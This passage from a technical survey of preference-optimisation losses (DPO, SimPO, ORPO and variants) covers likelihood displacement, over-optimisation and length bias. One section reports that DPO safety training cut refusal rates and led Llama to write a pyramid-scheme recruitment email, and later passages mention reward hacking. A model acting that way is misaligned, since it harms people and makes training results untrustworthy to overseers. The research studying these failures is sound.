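$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{c}_{k}, \; \sum_{k} h^{r}_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^{c}_{k} \Big\|^2$$

where c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses. Their theory predicts more displacement when the score is high. To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took sets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained on each set separately. The higher the scores in a set, the further the chosen responses' log-probability fell, and on the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that the cause was pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits, but edit distance did not predict displacement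 in this test.

Ren and Sutherland described a related mechanism, the squeezing effect, which comes from pushing down the rejected response. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable token's score rises the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. Only the most probable token has gained probability, so a chosen response that needs one of the others has become less likely.

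The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already improbable, which is common when another model wrote it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes this as a reason DPO often works better on the policy's own responses.

### When safety training reduced refusals

Displacement may often be harmless, since DPO has improved many models on general benchmarks. Razin and colleagues looked for harm by training Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, a task where good and bad responses are easy to tell apart.

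Each model wrote two responses to each of about 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both responses were of the same type, the reward model PairRM chose between them. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For example, Llama originally wrote two refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote the email after training. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

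Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, five times the rate in the original DPO experiments, and a lower rate might have done less damage. They then tried three changes to the loss or the data.

| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
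| DPO with a supervised fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on human-labelled responses from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger increase than with the fine-tuning term |

The human-labelled pairs always contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Filtering out pairs with high length-normalised CHES scores had a similar effect, because pairs with two responses of the same type tended to score high. Training on the filtered data increased refusals the most, even though the chosen responses still lost probability. A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore a poor measure of harm unless one also knows which responses gained probability. The filter left fewer than 20 pairs per model, and when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the data, refusals fell again.

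### Attempts to repair the loss

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. Writing Δ_c and Δ_r for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_c)\big]\Big)$$

The last term is zero until the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model, and then grows with the shortfall. In the opening example, Δ_c is −5 and Δ_r is −25. With λ at 5, the bracket becomes 20 − 25 = −5 and the loss is 0.97, which is higher than before training, so the policy can no longer reduce the loss by letting both probabilities fall in this way.

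Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss has a similar purpose, but holding the chosen response's probability steady does not protect all of the model's other abilities. Yuan (2026, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*) trained Qwen3.5-4B with such a term on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens. Across eight runs, the chosen responses' implicit reward hardly changed, and more than 96% of the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses came from pushing down the rejected ones. Accuracy fell by only 0.55 points at extracting details from filings, but by 30 points on a task that required the model to reply with one of five category labels.

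Most of the chosen responses in the training data were about 200 words long, and Yuan suggests that performance drops on tasks whose format is far from that style. Three tasks are too few to establish this. The study also had no run without the fine-tuning term, so it cannot show whether the term reduced the damage.

Other repairs limit how strongly DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens this effect once a rejected response has become very improbable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends the fine-tuning data so that rejected responses are less improbable when DPO begins, which slowed the decline in the probability of other responses. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and changes the optimiser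 while keeping the loss. Discarding nearly tied pairs is simpler, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that they still contain useful information. Its method searches for small changes to the model's parameters that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Removing the half of the DPO gradient that lowers the probability of rejected responses could be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the two halves separately and found that this half affected behaviour outside the training distribution late in training. This may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

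### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in RLHF using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised against the second model, and tracked the gold score. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid over-optimisation.

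In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the SLiC-HF loss at seven values of β each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. When the constraint keeping them close to it was weak, the 6.9-billion-parameter models generally performed best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse, well before they had seen any preference pair twice.

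The curve has roughly the shape that Gao and colleagues found for reward models. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b as fitted constants, the win rate follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the data support a hump-shaped curve more firmly than they support the specific formula. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO degraded less than the other two losses and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters, which supports Azar and colleagues' argument for bounding the target.

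For models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate, so a developer has to evaluate generated responses to decide when to stop training. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) identified two warning signs that are easier to measure, both in the policy's next-token probabilities. Performance tends to decline when the distribution over the top few tokens becomes less varied, and when those tokens' combined probability shrinks.

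The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues also shows why some displacement is normal. When developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from it. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is minus the KL divergence, −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so this average starts at zero and can only become negative as the policy changes. Win rates improved at first as the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, and worsened only when it had fallen too far.

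Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and add a chi-squared penalty. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio u = π/π_ref with u + log u (*SquareχPO*, 2025). This sum reaches 10 when u is about 8, whereas log u reaches 10 only when u is about 22,000. The policy can therefore fit the labels without such extreme increases, and Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee against over-optimisation. However, the change makes almost no difference when both ratios are far below 1. In the opening example, χPO's loss at the same β would still be 0.127, so χPO does not address displacement directly.

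### Responses absent from the data

Preference datasets typically contain only two of the vast number of possible responses to a prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows, in an idealised analysis, that DPO provides no signal about responses absent from the data. In a real network, the probabilities of those responses still change, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses.

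Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses and two contradictory labels. One label ranks the first response above the second, and the other ranks the second above the first. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two responses equal probability. A policy that produces each of them half the time is therefore optimal, but so is one that gives them equally small probabilities and nearly always produces the third. They also trained small recurrent networks on a single preference between two sequences, and the DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF losses all moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

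Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the derivation of the loss. They show that the same DPO loss follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy under that objective gives every response in the data, including the chosen one, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability.

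Pipano and colleagues' alternative, SquaredPO, replaces the function inside the KL divergence with one that has its minimum where the model and the reference model give a response the same probability. In effect, β increases as a response's probability falls. If the chosen response stays at its reference probability and β is 0.1, SquaredPO's loss reaches 0.127 once the rejected response falls to about 11% of its reference probability. DPO reaches the same loss only after the rejected response's probability falls by a factor of nearly 500 million. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Pipano and colleagues report competitive benchmark performance and less displacement than with DPO.

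### DPO against PPO

The original DPO paper claimed that DPO matched or beat PPO on small models. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested that claim on models of up to 34 billion parameters and concluded that PPO performed better.

The theoretical argument also uses three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the only preference label ranks the first above the second. Any policy that never produces the second response minimises the DPO loss, including one that produces the third 90% of the time. PPO cannot learn to produce the third response, because the KL penalty for a response with zero reference probability is infinite.

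The example depends on the reference model giving the third response zero probability, which the equivalence theorem for DPO rules out. If that probability were even slightly above zero, some reward function would fit the label equally well, and the same bad policy would be optimal for it. PPO's advantage is then practical, because its KL penalty also applies to the unlabelled responses it generates during training. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, both DPO and the reward model overvalued some unlabelled responses. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses improbable.

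Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming tasks. They also included iterative DPO, a variant of online DPO that retrains in rounds, using labels from a reward model or programming tests.

| Task | Model | Measure | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
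| SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems | Code Llama 34B | Solved within 5 attempts | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | Code Llama 34B | Solved within 5 attempts | 3.9% | Not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | Code Llama 34B | Solved with 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 samples | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

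The gap was moderate on dialogue, where GPT-4 rated PPO's response above DPO's in 42% of comparisons and below it in 30%, with the rest tied. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its responses were much less helpful.

The safety experiments show how much DPO depends on its data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. However, the pairs of safe responses had also taught the model which answers were more helpful, and helpfulness dropped sharply without them. Razin and colleagues later found that pairs of this kind were also responsible for lost refusals.

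DPO did worst at programming. After one epoch on correct and incorrect solutions from the CodeContests dataset, the policy wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved no problems. Label noise is an unlikely cause, because the labels depended on whether a program was correct. On APPS, iterative DPO left the policy slightly worse than before, even though the policy had written most of the training programs itself.

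The PPO in this comparison was carefully tuned. With a batch size of 64 and none of the researchers' improvements, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far below both iterative DPO and the model before training. It reached 44.4% only after the researchers normalised the reward signal, used much larger batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. The advantage also depended on model size, since on the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama even the tuned PPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning. The programming gap is much larger than the slight deficit Lambert found across later comparisons, so it is better evidence of how badly DPO can fail on a difficult task than of how it usually performs.

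## How SimPO works without a reference model

DPO scores a response by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model. After training, however, the policy generates responses without the reference model, using only its own probabilities. A policy can therefore have a low DPO loss on a pair and still be more likely to generate the rejected response. In the earlier example of a DPO training step, the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response, but the policy is still about 55 times as likely to generate the rejected one.

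Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ranked the two responses in each training pair separately by DPO's implicit reward and by the policy's average log-probability per token. Of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the average log-probability ranked almost half incorrectly. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) uses the average log-probability itself as the reward, so ranking by reward and ranking by average log-probability always give the same order.

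The average log-probability only approximates what guides generation. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the best of them, commonly ranks candidates by this average. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time without calculating an average over the response. Meng and colleagues used sampling for AlpacaEval 2, and they hypothesize that DPO falls short because its reward doesn't match what guides generation.

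### Building the loss

The simplest way to remove the reference model is to delete it from the DPO loss and use β log π(y | x) as the reward. That reward sums log-probabilities over tokens, so it penalises long responses. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The chosen response has the higher average, but the sums are −180 and −100, so the reward strongly favours the rejected one. If only the chosen response's probability changed, training would have to raise its average above −0.5 to reverse the order. Meng and colleagues argue that this pressure artificially inflates the probabilities of long sequences and can lead to degenerate output.

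SimPO therefore divides by the number of tokens:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

With β at 2, the two responses have rewards of −1.8 and −2.0, so the preferred response correctly ranks higher. RRHF, an earlier loss from 2023, also compared length-normalised log-probabilities, but it added a supervised fine-tuning term and had no target margin.

The target margin, γ, is the other component of SimPO. It is a positive constant that the loss subtracts from the difference between the two rewards:

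$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Statisticians call a term like γ in a Bradley-Terry model a home advantage. Here the rejected response has the advantage, and the chosen one must score well enough to overcome it. With γ at 1, the loss on the pair above is 1.17, compared with 0.60 without a margin. The loss falls to 0.69 when the chosen response's reward is higher by exactly γ. At that point, the average log-probabilities differ by γ/β, or 0.5, so a typical token in the chosen response is about 1.65 times as probable as one in the rejected response.

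The margin is a soft target because SimPO's loss, unlike IPO's, keeps falling once the gap passes it. When the gap reaches γ/β, the gradient still has half its maximum weight, and it never quite reaches zero. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident hallucinations, instead describes SimPO's push as lasting only until that point. The study warns that this push makes the policy more confident in chosen responses whether or not they are factually correct.

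Without a reference model, each training step needs two log-probabilities per pair instead of four. In tests on eight H100 GPUs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with a standard implementation of DPO. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the developer ran the reference model separately, before training. That would save little time in their setup, because they trained for one epoch and the reference model would still have to process every pair once.

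### Why long responses dominate DPO's updates

The gradient of the SimPO loss has the same general form as DPO's:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\beta \, s \left[\frac{1}{|y_c|} \nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_r|} \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

The weight s is σ(r_r − r_c + γ), where r_c and r_r are the SimPO rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. It is largest when the policy gives the rejected response a much higher average log-probability than the chosen one. For the pair above, s is 0.69. DPO gives every pair the same weight on the first step, but SimPO's weights can differ from the start because they depend on how the policy ranks the two responses.

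SimPO also divides the response's log-probability by its length. DPO's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the strength of the preference signal depends on how long the responses are, as *SteadyThought* (2026) notes. With β at 0.1, raising the log-probability of every token by 0.02 adds 0.2 to DPO's implicit reward for a 100-token response and 0.8 for a 400-token response. Under SimPO with β at 2, the same change adds 0.04 to the reward for either response.

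The gradient for a 400-token response sums four times as many token gradients as the gradient for a 100-token response. The total is rarely four times as large, because token gradients partly cancel, but long responses still tend to produce larger updates and dominate training. SimPO averages the token gradients instead, so each token in a short response has more influence than each token in a long one.

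Dividing by length also explains why SimPO's β looks so large. Meng and colleagues mostly used values of 2 to 2.5, compared with 0.1 or less for DPO. For a 200-token response, a β of 2 multiplies the summed log-probability by only 0.01.

### Testing the two parts

Meng and colleagues removed each part of SimPO in turn, and later added each part to DPO, in two setups based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For Mistral-Base, they fine-tuned the pretrained model themselves and then trained it on UltraFeedback's existing responses. For Mistral-Instruct, they started from a released instruction-tuned model and trained it on its own responses.

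| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Base | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Instruct | Arena-Hard, Mistral-Base | Arena-Hard, Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 | 17.1 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
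| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

Removing length normalisation hurt performance most. The resulting models wrote long, repetitive text, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were below DPO's. Removing the margin lowered this win rate by 4.7 percentage points on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct. The smaller drop may be noise, since the standard deviation of a raw win rate for Mistral-Instruct is about 1.4 points. Its margin was also much smaller, at 0.3 compared with 1.6 for Mistral-Base.

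To see how each loss treats length, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO, which was close to the figure for the model before preference training. Without normalisation, the policy also tended to misrank pairs in which the chosen response was shorter.

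These correlations do not predict how long a model's responses are. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Base trained with SimPO gave responses about 20% shorter than when trained without length normalisation, but about 26% longer than when trained with DPO. For Mistral-Instruct, normalisation made responses slightly longer on the same benchmark.

### Adding the same parts to DPO

Neither length normalisation nor a target margin reliably helps DPO. Length normalisation raised DPO's score by almost six points on Mistral-Base but lowered it by five on Mistral-Instruct. A target margin made no difference on Mistral-Base and lowered the score by almost four points on Mistral-Instruct.

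Meng and colleagues' explanation is that DPO already has a margin, which the reference model supplies. Rearranging the DPO loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

This implicit margin differs from pair to pair. In the opening example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 7 lower than the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the margin is −0.7, so DPO sets a lower target for this pair. If the chosen response's log-probability were 7 higher instead, the margin would be +0.7, and the policy would have to widen the gap beyond 7 to exceed it. Adding a fixed γ shifts every target by the same amount.

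The reference model also partly corrects for length. Its log-probability falls as a response gets longer, just as the policy's does, so much of the effect cancels in the log-ratio. Adding explicit length normalisation to DPO helped on Mistral-Base, where the training pairs have a strong length bias, but made results worse on Mistral-Instruct, where chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths. The implicit margin plausibly explains why a target margin adds nothing, but not why normalisation hurt on Mistral-Instruct.

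SimPO in effect replaces DPO's margin for each pair, the reference model's log-probability gap, with one constant. To see how much this loses, Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tracked that gap during a DPO run on Pythia 1B. The average gap in each batch stayed within a fairly narrow range, which suggests that a constant can be a reasonable substitute. But batch averages hide variation between individual pairs, which a constant cannot reproduce.

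### How much of the gain comes from length

DPO with length normalisation still scores responses relative to the reference model, so it keeps the mismatch that SimPO was designed to remove. Yet on Mistral-Base it came within half a point of SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, so most of SimPO's advantage over DPO in that setup appears to come from how SimPO handles length. On Mistral-Instruct, length-normalised DPO was ten points behind, so length does not fully explain SimPO's advantage.

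In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and left the losses unchanged. On Mistral-Base, this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 24.7% and SimPO's from 20.0% to 24.2%, eliminating SimPO's lead. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, DPO rose from 16.9% to 28.4% and SimPO from 28.0% to 33.8%, so SimPO stayed ahead.

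Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to early tokens. A poor opening can spoil the rest of a response, but the opening tokens have little influence on an average over hundreds of tokens. The researchers cut UltraFeedback responses at various points, had a model complete them, and found that most of the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses appeared early. On this view, SimPO still has a gap between its reward and generation because it weights all tokens in a response equally.

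SamPO, a method that reduces length bias by calculating the reward on a random subset of tokens without favouring early ones, helps to separate the two explanations. It raised DPO's win rate on Mistral-Base to 22.4%, achieving most of the gain from cutting responses, but lowered SimPO's slightly to 19.6%. DPO therefore seems to benefit mainly from more equal lengths, while SimPO, which already averages over length, seems to benefit only when the remaining tokens come from the start of the response.

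Cutting responses short does not always help. In one setup, it changed which response was better in about 6% of pairs and lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points. Xiao and colleagues also warn against it in mathematics, where the last token may be the decisive one.

Removing the mismatch has shown little benefit in mathematical reasoning. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) cites Meng and colleagues' 50% figure as one reason for DPO's weakness on long solutions. But Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved 54.2% of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set before preference training, 54.6% after DPO and 54.9% after SimPO, a difference of about 15 problems between the two methods.

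### Choosing the margin

Raising the target margin γ steadily increased the share of held-out pairs that SimPO's reward ranked correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins also spread the rewards more widely and lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses, which Meng and colleagues say can eventually make the model degenerate. Like DPO, SimPO is prone to likelihood displacement, in which chosen responses become less likely during training, because its loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

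The best margin varies between models and datasets. Across the four main setups, γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 and the ratio γ/β from 0.12 to 0.8. At a ratio of 0.12, the target is for a typical token in the chosen response to be about 1.1 times as probable as a typical token in the rejected one. At 0.8, the target is about 2.2 times.

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines why SimPO is hard to tune. Leaving γ aside, the gradient on a pair is proportional to βσ(−βΔ), where Δ is the chosen response's average log-probability minus the rejected response's. If the policy already ranks a pair correctly, with Δ at 0.5, raising β from 2 to 10 lowers this factor from 0.54 to 0.07. If it ranks the pair wrongly, with Δ at −0.5, the same change raises the factor from 1.5 to 9.9. Besides scaling the reward, a larger β therefore effectively filters out pairs that the policy already separates well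 and concentrates training on those it gets most wrong. Those may include mislabelled pairs, so a β that suits one dataset may be harmful on another.

They also trained Pythia 2.8B with different margins on pairs with small and large differences in reward, and compared win rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Difference in reward | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
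| Large | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that γ should match the differences already present in the data. Similar responses share many tokens that need no separation, so a large margin requires too large a gap between the remaining tokens. The experiment supports this only weakly, because β changed along with the data. With β at 2, a γ of 6 sets a target of 3 for the average log-probability gap, which would make a typical chosen token 20 times as probable as a typical rejected one. With β at 10, the same γ sets a target of only 0.6. The collapse in the first row may be due more to the large target gap than to the similarity of the responses.

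ξ-DPO, an alternative to SimPO, divides the gap between the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by the size of their sum, so β cancels. The developer calculates this ratio for every pair before training and sets the target near the top of the distribution, for example at the 95th percentile. Pairs that already exceed the target contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

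### Training without a KL penalty

SimPO has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point, but Meng and colleagues found that the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, measured on held-out chosen responses, stayed reasonably small. They attribute this to a low learning rate, training data that covers many topics and tasks, and language models' ability to learn new data without forgetting much. A larger β reduced the divergence, though less than it did for DPO. On Mistral-Base, a smaller β gave better results despite greater divergence, perhaps because staying close to a weak model has little value.

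The SimPO researchers also concede that their method could in principle lead to reward hacking, in which the policy reaches a low loss while its responses get worse. They didn't see this in properly tuned runs, but some of their models did get worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Users of the released Llama 3 models reported the decline, and the researchers traced it to the learning rate.

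| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The highest learning rate gave the best chat score but also caused the most forgetting. Gemma 2 9B did not show this trade-off. Its GSM8K accuracy was between 87.4% and 88.3% at three learning rates, compared with 87.4% before training.

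The missing KL penalty is probably not the main cause of the forgetting, because DPO had the same problem. In a separate GSM8K test of the same Llama model, using an earlier set of labels, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. On a later version of the model, adding a supervised fine-tuning term to SimPO recovered much of the loss, raising GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1%, but it also lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%.

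Çağatan and Akgün found less room for error with a weaker model. They trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on Reddit summaries at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to work well for DPO. The policy over-optimised at every margin they tried, more so at larger ones. SimPO performed much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Without a reference model to constrain it, the policy depends more on small updates.

### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

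Unlike DPO, SimPO did not come from a reinforcement learning objective. Çağatan and Akgün supply one by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] + \alpha \, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

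The constant α sets the size of the bonus. The rest of the derivation follows DPO's, but without the reference model. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r/α), the unknown sum Z(x) cancels as before, and the resulting loss is −log σ(α log π(y_c | x) − α log π(y_r | x)).

This is SimPO without length normalisation or a target margin. Çağatan and Akgün say explicitly that both are practical additions that do not follow from the theory. The derivation therefore explains why a loss without a reference model can make sense, but it leaves out the component that mattered most in the ablations.

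The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference model that gives every possible response equal probability. In the earlier three-response example, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, DPO's optimal policy had probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. With α at 1, the maximum-entropy policy has 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, because it doesn't depend on the reference model, which gave the first response the highest probability. The difference is much greater for real text. A trained reference model gives incoherent text almost no probability, whereas the uniform one gives it as much as fluent prose, so only the reward discourages the policy from producing it.

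Çağatan and Akgün tested the objective online, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and optimised against it with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike PPO, needs no extra network to estimate expected reward. They divided the entropy bonus by response length so that the policy could not increase it just by writing more. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

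At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well for training with a KL penalty, the maximum-entropy runs quickly over-optimised. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the smallest and largest models. The smallest improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without an entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with all six bonus sizes, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat the model it started from.

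When a policy drifts towards garbled text, the KL penalty pulls it back, while the length-normalised entropy bonus slightly favours the less probable text. Suppose the policy starts writing a garbled 50-token summary. It gives the summary an average log-probability of −5 per token, and the reference model gives it −8. With β at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × 50 × 3 = 7.5 from the reward. The entropy bonus adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, more than the 0.05 it would add for a fluent summary with an average of −1.

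The training records fit this explanation. Entropy bonuses grew in runs that over-optimised and shrank in stable ones. In the maximum-entropy runs, the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy kept increasing. Tightening PPO-style clipping, which limits the size of each update, did not prevent this at 2.8 billion parameters. When the researchers penalised entropy instead of rewarding it, the smallest model trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with suitable coefficients. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed to improve, so entropy cannot be the only cause. Each configuration had a single run, and all used the same summarisation task, so the odd result for the middle-sized model could partly reflect chance.

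Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids these failures offline because its training pairs are fixed. An online policy can generate strange text that the reward model scores too highly, and then learn to produce more of it. SimPO never scores newly generated text during training, and its target margin partly replaces the one a reference model would provide.

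## ORPO, and what the three losses share

SimPO needs no reference model, but Meng and colleagues still started every run from a model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) merges that stage with preference training. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) train a pretrained model directly on preference pairs, using a loss that trains it to imitate the chosen response and adds a small penalty for the rejected one.

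### Why imitation also raises rejected responses

In a pilot experiment, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They tracked the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair. The rejected responses became more probable along with the chosen ones, and some ended up more probable than their chosen counterparts.

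The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token. Raising that probability lowers the probability of other tokens, but only at that point in the chosen response. Once the rejected response diverges from the chosen one, its tokens follow different text, so the loss doesn't directly penalize them. The two responses usually share a topic, format and tone, so learning to write one also makes the other more likely.

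In the usual two-stage procedure, DPO has to correct this after fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues correct it during fine-tuning, taking the idea from earlier work that discouraged repetition by penalising high probabilities for recently used words. SLiC-HF and RRHF had already combined imitation with a ranking term, and Liu and colleagues note that RRHF imitates whichever candidate a reward model ranks highest.

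### The loss and its gradient

Like SimPO, ORPO starts from the average log-probability per token. Exponentiating it gives P, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, from which ORPO calculates odds:

$$P(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

The loss on a preference pair is

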